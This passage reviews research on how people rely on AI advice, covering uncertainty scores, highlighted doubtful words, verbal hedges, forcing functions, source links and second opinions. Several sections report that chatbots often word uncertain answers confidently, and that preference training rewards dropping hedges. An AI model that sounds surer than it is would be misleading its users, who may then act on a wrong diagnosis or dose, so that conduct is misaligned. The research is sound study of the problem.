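Only the word-level display clearly changed how often people agreed with the AI. It raised agreement by about six percentage points for both right and wrong answers, so people's accuracy did not improve. If the chatbot had been right 95% of the time, the same change would have raised their accuracy by about five points, even though they would have been no better at spotting its mistakes.

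People who saw the step-by-step diagram checked less than people with no display. They clicked on links 0.32 times per question instead of 0.56, and made 0.25 web searches instead of 0.34. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that these participants treated the diagram as a substitute for outside checking. One participant said the AI tool seemed "to summarize all key information".

People who saw the diagram searched about twice as often when the answer was wrong (0.34 times per question) as when it was right (0.16), while people with no display showed no clear difference. The diagram therefore seems to have reduced searching mainly on right answers, where there was no error to find. But people who saw it also clicked on fewer links when the answer was wrong, and they accepted just as many wrong answers as people with no display.

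Checking often failed because the questions were so hard, and a search engine is little help to someone who can't understand the results. A participant who reported carefully verifying the answers on the web, and feeling very confident afterwards, got half of them right.

The scores may not have been informative either. Villavicencio and colleagues balanced the questions by whether the model's answer was right and by how much uncertainty it expressed. If they balanced the two independently, high uncertainty was as common among right answers as among wrong ones, and no display could have helped. They also left the scores uncorrected, to match what current systems might show. One participant noticed that the AI's certainty "did not always match the quality of its answers". The experiment is good evidence of how people react to poor scores, but they might react differently if the scores were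 informative.

### Why more detail can increase agreement

Marking words as doubtful can make people more willing to accept an answer, possibly because the marks also change how the rest of the text looks. If three words in a paragraph are red, a reader may assume that the others have been checked and found reliable. Villavicencio and colleagues similarly suggest that word-level marks give "local reassurance". However, the highlights that Bo and colleagues tested didn't make people follow more of the advice.

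*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports a similar pattern when an AI's advice was broken down into its parts. For each percentage-point increase in how often people followed right advice, they rejected wrong advice 0.88 points less often. The figure would have been 1 if they had become equally more likely to accept all advice, right or wrong, so the breakdown barely improved their ability to choose which advice to follow.

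People may also mistake detail for extra evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows mathematically that AI help can make decisions worse when a person treats the AI's recommendation as independent of what she already knows, even though both are based partly on the same facts. Something similar could happen with a detailed display. A reader who treats a chatbot's answer, its reasoning and the score for each step as three separate reasons to believe the answer is counting one source three times, because they all come from the same model.

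Several studies have found that additional information makes people more confident without making them more accurate. In face-matching experiments described in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, people deciding whether two photographs showed the same person were more likely to answer "definitely" when the AI's verdict came with a similarity score. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that people's average confidence barely changed when they saw an AI's prediction, but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 when they saw an explanation of it. The explanation did not make them more accurate than the prediction alone did. *What large language models know and what people think they know* found that longer explanations raised users' confidence even when the extra text didn't make the answers more accurate.

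Detail also takes effort to use. *U-Lens* (2026) points out that readers of a long answer still have to decide which of the uncertain parts matter for their task and what to do about them. In advice about ringworm, for example, a red mark on the Latin name of the fungus is harmless, but one on the number of weeks of treatment is worth a call to the pharmacist. A reader in a hurry may treat both the same way, or just notice that most of the page isn't red. In Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment, some participants said the coloured words guided their attention, but others called them "visual noise".

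### Highlighting doubtful facts or hiding them

Factuality highlights mark claims that are likely to be false, not words merely because the model could have used a synonym. Do and Geyer describe an earlier experiment in which Do and colleagues coloured every phrase of an answer by how factual it was. This made the answer easier to check and increased people's trust in it. But when Vasconcelos and colleagues studied AI-written code, highlights on the parts most likely to need editing puzzled some users, who wondered why the AI pointed out its own mistakes instead of leaving them out.

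Do and Geyer tested that idea on 148 people, who answered questions with the help of AI-written text. Suppose the text says "He studied architecture before moving to Paris in 1950", and the part about Paris is doubtful. Some participants saw such a sentence unchanged, some saw the doubtful part highlighted, and some saw the reliable part highlighted. For others, the doubtful part was replaced by two dots in brackets or by vaguer wording, such as "to another country in the 1950s".

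People trusted the AI more when the doubtful part was missing or vague, and they thought the answers were just as good. The extra trust may well have been justified, because those answers contained fewer false statements. But Do and Geyer measured trust, not whether people made better decisions. They also used labels from human annotators to identify the false claims and corrected the vague versions by hand. An automatic system would miss some false claims, and a reader who thought the text had been cleaned up might be less likely to question the ones that remained.

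Hiding information is also a problem when the doubtful detail is the one the reader needs. If a chatbot has low confidence in whether a dose is 200 or 400 milligrams, "a moderate dose" is true but doesn't tell the reader how much to take. A gap in brackets at least lets the reader see what to ask the pharmacist, whereas a vague sentence that reads smoothly may not.

### Clinicians and drivers

These displays should help experts more than crowdworkers taking a medical quiz, because experts have more knowledge of their own to rely on. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites some evidence that they can help experts. In work by Tschandl and colleagues (2020), AI help with confidence scores led to more accurate medical diagnoses than AI help without them. In the paper's own question-answering experiments, however, the AI's confidence only weakly predicted whether people switched to its answer. The quality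 of the AI's explanation mattered more.

Explanations can also mislead clinicians. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes a *Nature Medicine* study of primary care doctors and laypeople in which adding an explanation to the AI's recommendation sometimes did more harm than good.

*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) describes a tool that forecasts how many nurses a hospital will need. Experts who saw how uncertain the forecast was felt less confident in their decisions than those who saw the forecast alone, and adding the tool's past performance did not significantly change this. The experts' confidence had no clear relationship with how well they performed, so the lower confidence doesn't show whether their schedules got better or worse.

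Nearly all of these experiments lasted a single session, but *Missing Pieces* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) followed 51 people who drove or delivered for companies such as Uber and DoorDash. For seven working days, they received a recommended schedule with an estimate of their earnings. Some saw only average earnings, while others also saw a pessimistic and an optimistic figure. Before the seven days began, drivers who saw the range rated their trust at 4.18 out of 5, compared with 3.34 for those who saw only weekly and hourly averages.

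A third version had the range but described the earnings more cautiously, as what "a driver" following the schedule would earn "on average" instead of what "you" would earn. Trust in this version was only 3.37, so the new wording cancelled the benefit of the range. Chen and colleagues think the range helped because drivers could plan with it, whereas they could infer little about their own earnings from the average driver's.

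Over the week, trust and reliance seemed to grow faster among drivers with the plain range than among those with averages, but the differences narrowly missed statistical significance. The groups were also very small, and people dropped out unevenly. Seven of the 12 drivers with the plain range finished the study, compared with 11 of the 12 who had the range with the cautious wording, which suggests the wording didn't put people off. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether any of the displays helped drivers choose better hours.

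The drivers could compare the estimates with their own experience. One, who delivered food in Chicago, always earned more than the average figure, so he treated it as the low end of what he could expect. Another couldn't believe the pessimistic figures, reasoning that nobody would work for four or five dollars an hour.

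## Hedges in the wording of the answer

A chatbot can express doubt with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but this looks like ringworm", instead of a percentage or coloured words. People hedge this way with each other every day. A hedge can go beside the claim it applies to and include a reason for the doubt, such as a blurred photograph. But it is vaguer than a number, and the same model writes both the advice and the doubt about it.

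### From the model's doubt to the reader's decision

Suppose the man with the rash sends a photograph of it to a chatbot that would diagnose ringworm from that photograph in seven out of ten attempts, so its internal confidence by that measure is 70%. It writes "This is probably ringworm". He takes "probably" to mean about 90% and buys the antifungal cream without asking anyone.

Information can get lost both when a chatbot words its answer and when someone reads it. A chatbot might write "probably" when it is 55% or 95% confident, or leave the word out. One reader might take the word to mean 60% and another 70%. Even two people who both read it as 70% could sensibly make different choices about checking the answer with a pharmacist, if one lives next door to a pharmacist and the other would have to drive for an hour.

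Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, measured how differently people read hedges. They used GPT-5 mini to write answers in seven languages with many different expressions of confidence. Up to ten native speakers of each language gave the lowest and highest probability that each wording suggested. For English, the average range was about 23 percentage points wide, and some people's ranges didn't overlap.

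Compared with the other groups, Italian and Hindi speakers read the most doubtful phrases as more confident, and Japanese speakers read the most confident phrases as less confident. But each language had its own set of machine-written phrases, so some of the difference may come from the phrases rather than the readers.

### What readers miss in an ordinary answer

In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers and colleagues compared models' internal confidence with the confidence of people who read the models' answers. The 301 participants, all in the United States, each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini.

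When the answers came with the models' usual explanations, people could hardly tell right ones from wrong ones. The area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance, was only about 0.6 for people's estimates, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal confidence. Steyvers and colleagues call this difference the discrimination gap. They also found a calibration gap, meaning that people's estimates were much further from the models' real accuracy than the models' confidence was. On the multiple-choice questions, people's estimates were mostly too high.

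The calibration gap depends partly on the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, and the models got only 50% to 63% right. Someone who expects a chatbot to be right 80% of the time would look overconfident in this experiment, but could be about right, or even too cautious, on everyday questions. The discrimination gap is harder to explain this way, since knowing a model's overall accuracy wouldn't have helped anyone pick out its mistakes.

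In a second set of experiments, the answers began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People's confidence in the answers rose and fell with these words, as it should. But it also rose with the length of the explanation, even though longer explanations didn't help people spot mistakes. GPT-3.5's long explanations were typically 115 words and its short ones 34. A long explanation after "I am not sure" may therefore weaken the effect of the hedge.

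The researchers had varied the wording regardless of how confident the model was. To find out what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence, they kept only the cases in which it happened to do so, and both gaps narrowed. UC Irvine (2025) announced the study with the claim that developers can train these tools to help users gauge uncertainty. That may be true, but the researchers only simulated such a model by selecting from their data.

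The matching words gave people a better idea of which answers to doubt, but did not make people's own answers more accurate. On the multiple-choice questions, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

### "I'm not sure, but" and "It's not clear, but"

People who can look things up are in a better position. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 Americans answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions using any source they liked. One group had no AI, while the others saw AI answers with links to sources. These answers were based on real ones from Microsoft's Copilot, and half were wrong.

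One of these groups saw no hedges. In another, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like". In the last group, half began with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

| | No AI | AI without hedges | "It's not clear, but" | "I'm not sure, but" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI's answer | 58% | 81% | 78% | 75% |
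| Gave the right answer | 74% | 64% | 68% | 73% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers, out of 5 | – | 3.95 | 3.80 | 3.66 |
| Willingness to use the AI, out of 5 | – | 3.25 | 3.36 | 2.91 |

The first-person hedges clearly reduced agreement and raised accuracy. Agreement also fell and accuracy also rose with the impersonal hedges, but by amounts that could be due to chance. The two hedged groups didn't differ significantly from each other on either measure, so these results don't prove that "I'm not sure" works better than "It's not clear".

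People did explain the two hedges somewhat differently. Those who saw "I'm not sure" more often blamed the limits of the AI, while those who saw "It's not clear" more often blamed a hard question or conflicting sources. That could matter because people have a reason to look elsewhere if they think the AI is weak, but may not bother if they think nobody knows the answer.

Kim and colleagues chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one. The next table compares the two kinds of answer within each group. It comes from an exploratory analysis, so the figures are rough.

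| | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm not sure" group, unhedged answers | 92% | 56% |
| "I'm not sure" group, hedged answers | 89% | 48% |
| "It's not clear" group, unhedged answers | 95% | 67% |
| "It's not clear" group, hedged answers | 83% | 52% |

Over-reliance fell in both groups, and under-reliance rose by less. The hedges did not indicate which answers were wrong, so people must have found that out for themselves. Those in the first-person group reported doing their own web search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. The hedge seems to have worked like the disclaimer on the LSAT questions, by prompting people to look again at something they were able to check.

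Even so, people followed about half of the hedged wrong answers, while the group without AI reached the same wrong conclusions only 35% of the time. The group without AI was also at least as accurate overall as any group with AI, so the hedges did not fully undo the harm from an adviser that was wrong half the time.

### The same words from another chatbot

A reader's response to a hedge also depends on what else the chatbot has written. In *REL-A.I.*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested this with a trivia game. Players saw a question and only the opening words of an AI agent's reply, such as "I'm pretty sure it's". They could rely on the hidden answer, which won a point if right and lost one if wrong, or look the answer up later for no points. Relying therefore gained points on average whenever the hidden answer was more likely right than wrong.

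Fifty people played with two agents. Both agents used moderate phrases such as "I think it's" for 20 of their 30 answers. For the other ten, one agent used confident phrases such as "I'm certain it's", and the other used doubtful ones. Players relied on the moderate phrases about five percentage points more often when they came from the doubtful agent. For "I'm pretty sure it's", the difference was about 20 points. The phrase sounds more confident from an agent that also says "it could be" than from one that also says "I'm certain".

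Players also relied on moderate phrases more often for questions about college mathematics (58.5% of the time) than for questions about law (49.6%), perhaps because they expect computers to be good at mathematics. Greetings such as "I'm happy to help!" made the agent seem much warmer but raised reliance by under 2% on average. People who came to see the friendly agent as more competent relied on it considerably more, but they may have thought it competent for reasons other than the greetings.

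These results suggest that it would be hard to give each phrase a fixed meaning. Even if a company made sure that answers with "I think" were right 60% of the time, its users would still read the phrase differently in a maths lesson and a legal query. However, the players never saw the answers, so they had little but the phrasing to go on. In ordinary use, the content of an answer would probably matter more and the context of the hedge less.

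### Do models hedge when they are unsure?

In 2023, models rarely hedged unless asked. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) gave hard multiple-choice questions to nine models from the GPT, Llama 2 and Claude families. With a plain prompt, only 5% of answers contained any expression of confidence or doubt. When asked to include such expressions, most of the models expressed confidence more often than doubt, and 47% of the confidently worded answers were wrong.

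An answer without hedges sounds certain to readers. In a version of the trivia game from the same study, people relied on plain statements such as "It's Nouakchott" nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on "I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott".

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, proposed a way to score how well a model's wording fits its internal confidence. Decisiveness is the probability that a reader would take from the wording alone. The score for an answer is:

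faithfulness = 1 − average gap between decisiveness and internal confidence

An answer's score is the average of the scores for its claims. If a model is 70% confident of ringworm and writes "It's ringworm", which has a decisiveness of 1, the claim scores 0.7. If it writes "It's probably ringworm", and readers take that to mean 70%, the claim scores 1. Hedging a claim the model is certain of also lowers the score.

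To compare models, Yona and colleagues gave equal weight to every level of confidence, so a model that never hedges scores 0.5. The GPT and Gemini models they tested scored between 0.52 and 0.57 with an ordinary prompt. Asking the models to hedge raised the best score to 0.70, but they often hedged when they were confident and answered decisively when they weren't.

*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) found similar results a year later, when it tested 16 models on ten sets of questions. Average faithfulness scores ran from 0.36 to 0.54 without a request for hedges and from 0.50 to 0.62 with the best simple request. Techniques for making a model's confidence match its accuracy didn't reliably help, and two of the three tested made the wording far less faithful. More elaborate instructions, which prompted models to reflect on their confidence before answering, improved faithfulness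 by up to 61%.

One objection to all of these tests is that a model might use words in its own way. If its "perhaps" always went with high confidence, a regular user could learn that. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, looked for this kind of consistency in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They calculated a model's average internal confidence when it used each phrase, then checked how well that average predicted its confidence on other questions.

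The predictions for GPT-5 were off by an average of 11 percentage points on new questions of the same type and 26 on different types of question. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the errors were 8 and 12 points. So a user who has learned from trivia how to interpret "probably" in GPT-5's answers can't safely apply that to questions about medicine.

The phrases also differed little in the confidence they corresponded to. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the spread between phrases was only 8% of the average confidence. If that average were 80%, a typical phrase would be about six points from it, which leaves little room for a difference between "possibly" and "very likely".

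Most models ranked their phrases in a fairly similar order from one task to the next. But for several models, much of this consistency came from the difference between hedged and unhedged answers. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged answers, the correlation between rankings for Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.86 to 0.39. Readers of such a model may do best to notice whether an answer is hedged and not worry much about which hedge it uses.

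Terranova and colleagues compared hedges with other signs of confidence in 23 versions of fairly small open models. On multiple-choice questions, hedges were better calibrated than percentages that the models wrote, but worse than the models' internal probabilities. When the models had to write their own answers, hedges did better than internal probabilities, but neither would be much use, with calibration errors of 0.49 and 0.54 (zero is perfect).

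English answers were better calibrated than those in any of the other six languages, although the difference from French could be due to chance. A Japanese speaker who asks one of these models about a rash would get a less reliable indication of the model's uncertainty than an English speaker would. Larger models were better calibrated than smaller ones, so the strongest current models may hedge more accurately than any in this comparison.

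### Why training can favour confident wording

Developers often train chatbots on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers and choose the one they like better, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices. The developers then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If people tend to choose answers without hedges, the chatbot will learn to leave hedges out.

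In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-3 and Llama 2 models without preference training wrote more doubtful phrases than confident ones, while the versions with preference training did the reverse. They also found that a widely available reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, confident phrases 0.82 and doubtful phrases −1.86.

The human choices behind that reward model show a dislike of expressed doubt but no preference for expressed confidence. Phrases expressing doubt appeared in 5.02% of rejected answers and 4.47% of chosen ones. Confident phrases were also slightly more common in rejected answers. People liked plain statements best, and readers treat these as confident.

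It is reasonable to prefer "It's ringworm" to "I'm not sure, but it may be ringworm" when both are right, because the first is quicker to read and easier to act on. The preference becomes a problem when the person comparing the answers doesn't know whether it is ringworm. Someone who could check every answer would mark down the plain statement whenever it was wrong, which would give the chatbot an incentive to keep its hedges.

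Preference training can't be the whole explanation. In the *MetaFaith* tests, models without it were less faithful than their trained versions when asked to hedge, probably because they were worse at following instructions. Steyvers and colleagues suggest another cause. Once a model has written "The answer is A", it is most likely to go on to argue for A, however uncertain the choice was.

### Hedging everything

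If a company trained its chatbot to start every answer with a hedge such as "I think", readers could not use the hedges to identify the wrong answers, just as they can't use the small-print warning that "AI can make mistakes". Constant hedging might even be worse than small print, because the chatbot would no longer make plain statements, which are the reader's best sign that it is sure.

Defenders of hedges reply that a faithful hedge varies with the answer and so works as a selective warning. They are right in principle, but the faithfulness score is a poor way to show it. A model could score 0.75 by giving every answer the same middling hedge, with a decisiveness of 0.5, because that would be at most 0.5 away from its true confidence and 0.25 away on average. That score is higher than any Yona and colleagues reported and higher than the averages for all 16 models in *MetaFaith*, even with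 the best simple request.

A better test is whether a model's wording is more doubtful when its confidence is lower. Yona and colleagues found only a weak link, even in two of their best results. Liu and colleagues compared average wording with average confidence across sets of questions, and for 14 of their 16 models the correlation was between −0.22 and 0.23. The hedging in those models' answers varied, but had little relation to their confidence. The 2026 results suggest that the presence of a hedge is now informative, at least when the prompt asks for hedges.

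Even faithful hedges help only if readers respond to them appropriately. Suppose a chatbot gets 95 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, and readers follow its answers at the rates in the "I'm not sure" group. They would make about 90 correct decisions if it never hedged and about 87 if it always did. If it hedged four of its five wrong answers and only a tenth of its right ones, they would still make about 90, because they would react too weakly to the hedges to benefit from them.

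A reader who followed every unhedged answer and successfully checked the 13 or 14 hedged ones would get 99 right. The readers in this calculation do worse because they are assumed to behave like the participants in an experiment where hedges were added at random, and those participants had no reason to treat hedged answers very differently from unhedged ones.

People can learn to use hedges to spot wrong answers once they have seen that the hedges are reliable. In another version of the trivia game in *Relying on the Unreliable*, an agent used doubtful phrases only for wrong answers and confident ones only for right answers, and players found out after each round how they had done. They made the right choice 97% of the time. This is a best case, since the hedges were perfect, there were only 25 players, and the researchers left out the lowest-scoring fifth.

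### Users prefer a confident chatbot

Hedging may also discourage people from using an AI. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, "I'm not sure" was the only wording that clearly improved accuracy and the only one that made people less willing to use the AI. One participant called the AI "very non-committal". In the *REL-A.I.* game, 74% of players were willing to play again with the confident agent and 39.8% with the doubtful one, which they also rated as less competent.

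Those players may have been acting reasonably. A confident agent is the better partner if its confidence reflects its ability, and they had no way to tell whether it did. But a company that trains its chatbot to hedge honestly could lose customers to a rival whose chatbot sounds surer without being more accurate.

The penalty may depend on how a chatbot hedges. Hedging with "It's not clear, but" didn't reduce people's willingness to use the AI. In *MetaFaith*, human judges preferred answers written with the reflective instructions to answers written with a simple request for hedges 83% of the time. This suggests that people care where the hedges go, but it doesn't show that they would prefer either kind of answer to a plain statement, because the judges were choosing between two ways of hedging.

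Confident mistakes also harm players' choices, though the effect takes longer to appear. In two more versions of the game in *Relying on the Unreliable*, the agent's wording was misleading five times in the first 20 rounds and faithful in the last 30. Players who had seen five needless hedges recovered completely and made the right choice in 98% of the later rounds, compared with only 86% for players who had seen five confident mistakes.

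## Making people think or check before they accept

Notices, percentages and hedges all leave people free to accept an answer immediately. Designers can also change the procedure so that people have to think before accepting an answer, or can check it more easily. In Marsh's model, "trust, but verify" is for people whose trust is below the cooperation threshold. A change of procedure can also make people stop and think when they have enough trust to go ahead. For people with too little trust, an easy check can provide an alternative to ignoring the advice.

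The main changes target different causes of over-reliance.

| Change | Cause it targets |
|---|---|
| The person answers before seeing the advice | Anchoring on the AI's answer |
| The advice appears after a delay | Accepting an answer before thinking about the question |
| The advice appears only on request | Taking whatever is on the screen |
| The AI argues for more than one answer | Hearing only the case for the AI's choice |
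| The answer has links to sources | The effort of checking |
| A second adviser gives an opinion | Treating one adviser as the authority |

### Answering first, waiting and asking

Psychologists call the first three changes cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt a quick, intuitive decision and push the person to reason about it. Doctors already use some, such as checklists and "diagnostic time-outs".

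*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested forcing functions on 199 people. For each photograph of a meal, participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one with a similar flavour. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised and suggested replacements. On a quarter of the meals, it missed the main source of carbohydrate. A careful participant might notice, for example, that the rice on the plate was not on the list.

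Some participants saw the AI's suggestion at once. Others saw it only after answering on their own, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button. Another group had no AI. The table shows how well participants identified the main source of carbohydrate.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
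| Right on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Over-reliance fell by 16 percentage points, but overall accuracy hardly changed. The figures imply that people's accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% on meals where the AI was right. So forcing did more than make people generally cautious, because it helped them more when the AI was wrong than it hurt them when it was right. But the AI was wrong rarely enough that the two effects almost cancelled out. At these rates, forcing would raise accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than about one time in five, and would lower it by about four percentage points if the AI were wrong 5% of the time.

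The three forcing functions did about equally well, so the experiment can't show whether anchoring, haste or habit did most of the damage.

Participants rated the forcing designs more complex (2.95 out of 5) than the designs that showed the suggestion at once (2.64). They also liked and trusted the forcing designs slightly less on average, though those differences could be due to chance. Across all the designs, people did best on the questions the AI got wrong when they liked and trusted the system least.

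Buçinca and colleagues also split participants into two groups by "need for cognition", which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers (the right ingredient and the best replacement) from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy such thinking, but only from 3% to 6% among the others. They warn that forcing could widen the gap between the two groups. The evidence for this is mixed, because both groups got much better at picking out the main source of carbohydrate, by 21 and 17 points. Only the people who enjoy effortful thinking trusted and liked the forcing designs less, so stricter forcing might be acceptable to the others, who need it most.

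Forcing people to think before they accept advice doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people considered the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing interventions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, and they did particularly badly with people low in need for cognition. Perhaps the evidence was harder to use, since 30 seconds is enough to see the rice on a plate but may not help much with a question about violence.

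### Arguments on both sides

A delay gives people time to think but doesn't give them a specific question to consider. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) mentions a stricter example from medicine, which is to require an alternative hypothesis before a doctor accepts a diagnosis. A chatbot could do something similar for the man with the rash by making the best case for ringworm and then the best case for a reaction to his washing powder, whereas an ordinary explanation supports only the answer the chatbot has already given.

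There is little direct evidence that it helps to make people think or check before they accept an AI's advice. Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, tested a milder version, in which an AI asked people questions to make them reflect on its advice about meals for diabetics. The questions did not significantly improve accuracy, but only 18 people saw them, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

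In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people answer factual and mathematical questions with ChatGPT. The participants then tried again with follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT why its answer might be wrong. In 44 of 47 tasks, their final answer stayed the same. In two of the other three, they switched to the right answer after ChatGPT did. Questioning a chatbot further may achieve little if the same model supplies all the arguments.

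Presenting both sides also has a risk. If ringworm is 95% likely and the washing powder 5%, two equally well-written arguments could make the two causes seem equally likely and lead the man to reject good advice.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Many experiments have found that explanations don't reduce over-reliance. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that this is because checking an explanation usually takes about as much effort as doing the task. Someone who has to read a long passage to check the AI's explanation could answer the question herself with about the same effort, or skip the reading and accept the AI's answer.

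In one experiment, participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw the AI's route highlighted. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall.

On small mazes, the highlighted route made no difference to over-reliance, since people could solve the maze as easily as they could check the route. On the largest mazes, it reduced over-reliance and, in an exploratory analysis, raised accuracy. Written directions, such as "left, up, right", were harder to follow and worked no better than no explanation. In another version, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it followed a wrong answer. People also over-relied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

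These results support the earlier rule about when a check is worth making. They also suggest that much over-reliance is a choice about effort, and that designers can change that choice by making mistakes easier to see. But the maze was an ideal case, because a wrong answer always came with a visible fault. A chatbot that wrongly diagnoses ringworm can give a sensible description of ringworm that contains no visible mistake.

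### Sources and contradictions

Kim and colleagues tested whether links to sources could make a chatbot's answers easier to check. In their main experiment, 308 Americans each answered eight hard questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with an AI answer, which was wrong half the time. The AI answers included a paragraph of explanation, three links, both, or neither.

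| | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

When people saw only the answer, they agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Adding explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Adding only sources made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, as a good warning should.

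The best design still depends on how accurate the adviser is. When half the answers were wrong, people did slightly better with sources alone than with sources and an explanation. At the rates in the table, if the AI were right 95% of the time, people would get 77% right with both and 71% with sources alone.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link. When people did click, they spent about two minutes on the question instead of one, and they overruled the AI's wrong answers 37% of the time, compared with 24% when they didn't click. People chose whether to click, so the links may not explain the whole difference. The sources were real and mostly accurate, but even the people who clicked usually ended up with the wrong answer when the AI was wrong.

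Links can also reassure people who don't open them. When the AI was wrong and gave no explanation, adding links raised people's average confidence in their own answers from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7. People who see links to respectable sites may assume that the sites support the answer. A hedge might prompt them to check. In a pilot study of only six people by Sohn, Hong and Park, *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, people opened the source for 70% of answers that included "I'm not sure", compared with 30% of answers without it.

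People agreed with 70% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83% of those whose explanations were consistent. One contradictory explanation said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for South America. The contradictions arose naturally, and in only three of the 12 wrong explanations, so those questions may have been easier for other reasons. Still, readers can find contradictions without looking anything up, and Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect and highlight them.

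### A second adviser

A second opinion should make people less likely to treat one adviser as the authority. Raees and Papangelis list second opinions among the methods that improve appropriate reliance, but the benefit seems to depend on when people see them.

Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, asked people to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative, with advice from an AI. When a second opinion always appeared beside the advice, over-reliance fell and under-reliance rose. It made no difference whether people were told the second opinion came from another person or another AI. In the first experiment, people also took longer, and they were no more accurate overall, partly because the second opinion often disagreed with the AI when the AI was right.

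In a third experiment, people could choose whether to ask for a second opinion. Those who asked at least once over-relied less without under-relying more, but only when the second opinion usually agreed with the AI. These people may have been more careful to begin with. Among everyone who had the option, under-reliance rose as before.

Two AI advisers can also mislead people together. *AI, Take the Wheel* describes quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players worked in teams with AI systems. On some questions, the players agreed on an answer, then saw the answers of two AIs and chose a final answer. Combining answering first with a second adviser worked well. The players' first answers were right 43% of the time and their final answers 82%.

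Teams of expert players who had found the right answer by themselves gave it up for an AI's wrong one only 1.7% of the time. When both AIs agreed on a wrong answer, this rose to more than 10%. The overall rate appears to include questions on which neither AI was wrong, which would explain part of the rise.

When a team started with a wrong answer and one AI gave the same answer, the team failed to adopt the other AI's right answer 64.5% of the time. Across all questions, teams missed a right AI answer 3.9% of the time. Answering first protects people from anchoring on the AI, but if their first answer is wrong, an AI may confirm it.

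### Why agreement is weak evidence

If two advisers make mistakes independently and each is wrong 5% of the time, they will both be wrong on 0.25% of questions. But two chatbots may have learned the same misconception from similar training text, in which case asking the second is a much weaker check on the first.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. It applies equally to two advisers answering yes-or-no questions. If their error rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, then:

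share of questions on which both are wrong = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The first part is what independent mistakes would produce, and the rest comes from shared ones. The next table applies the formula to 1,000 questions, with each adviser wrong on 50.

| Correlation between errors | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on which both are wrong | 2.5 | 14 | 26 | 50 |
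| Chance that an agreed answer is wrong | 0.3% | 1.5% | 2.8% | 5% |
| Questions on which they disagree | 95 | 71 | 48 | 0 |

In tests of 15 open models, Gorbett and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.25 for the models' written verdicts. At that level, agreement between two models still cuts the chance of error from 5% to 1.5%, but anyone who assumed the models were independent would underestimate the remaining chance of error by a factor of more than five. In the worst results from those tests, agreement offered little reassurance, since up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false.

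Choosing chatbots from different companies helps little. When Gorbett and colleagues read models' verdicts from their internal states, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the internal states, that share rose slightly.

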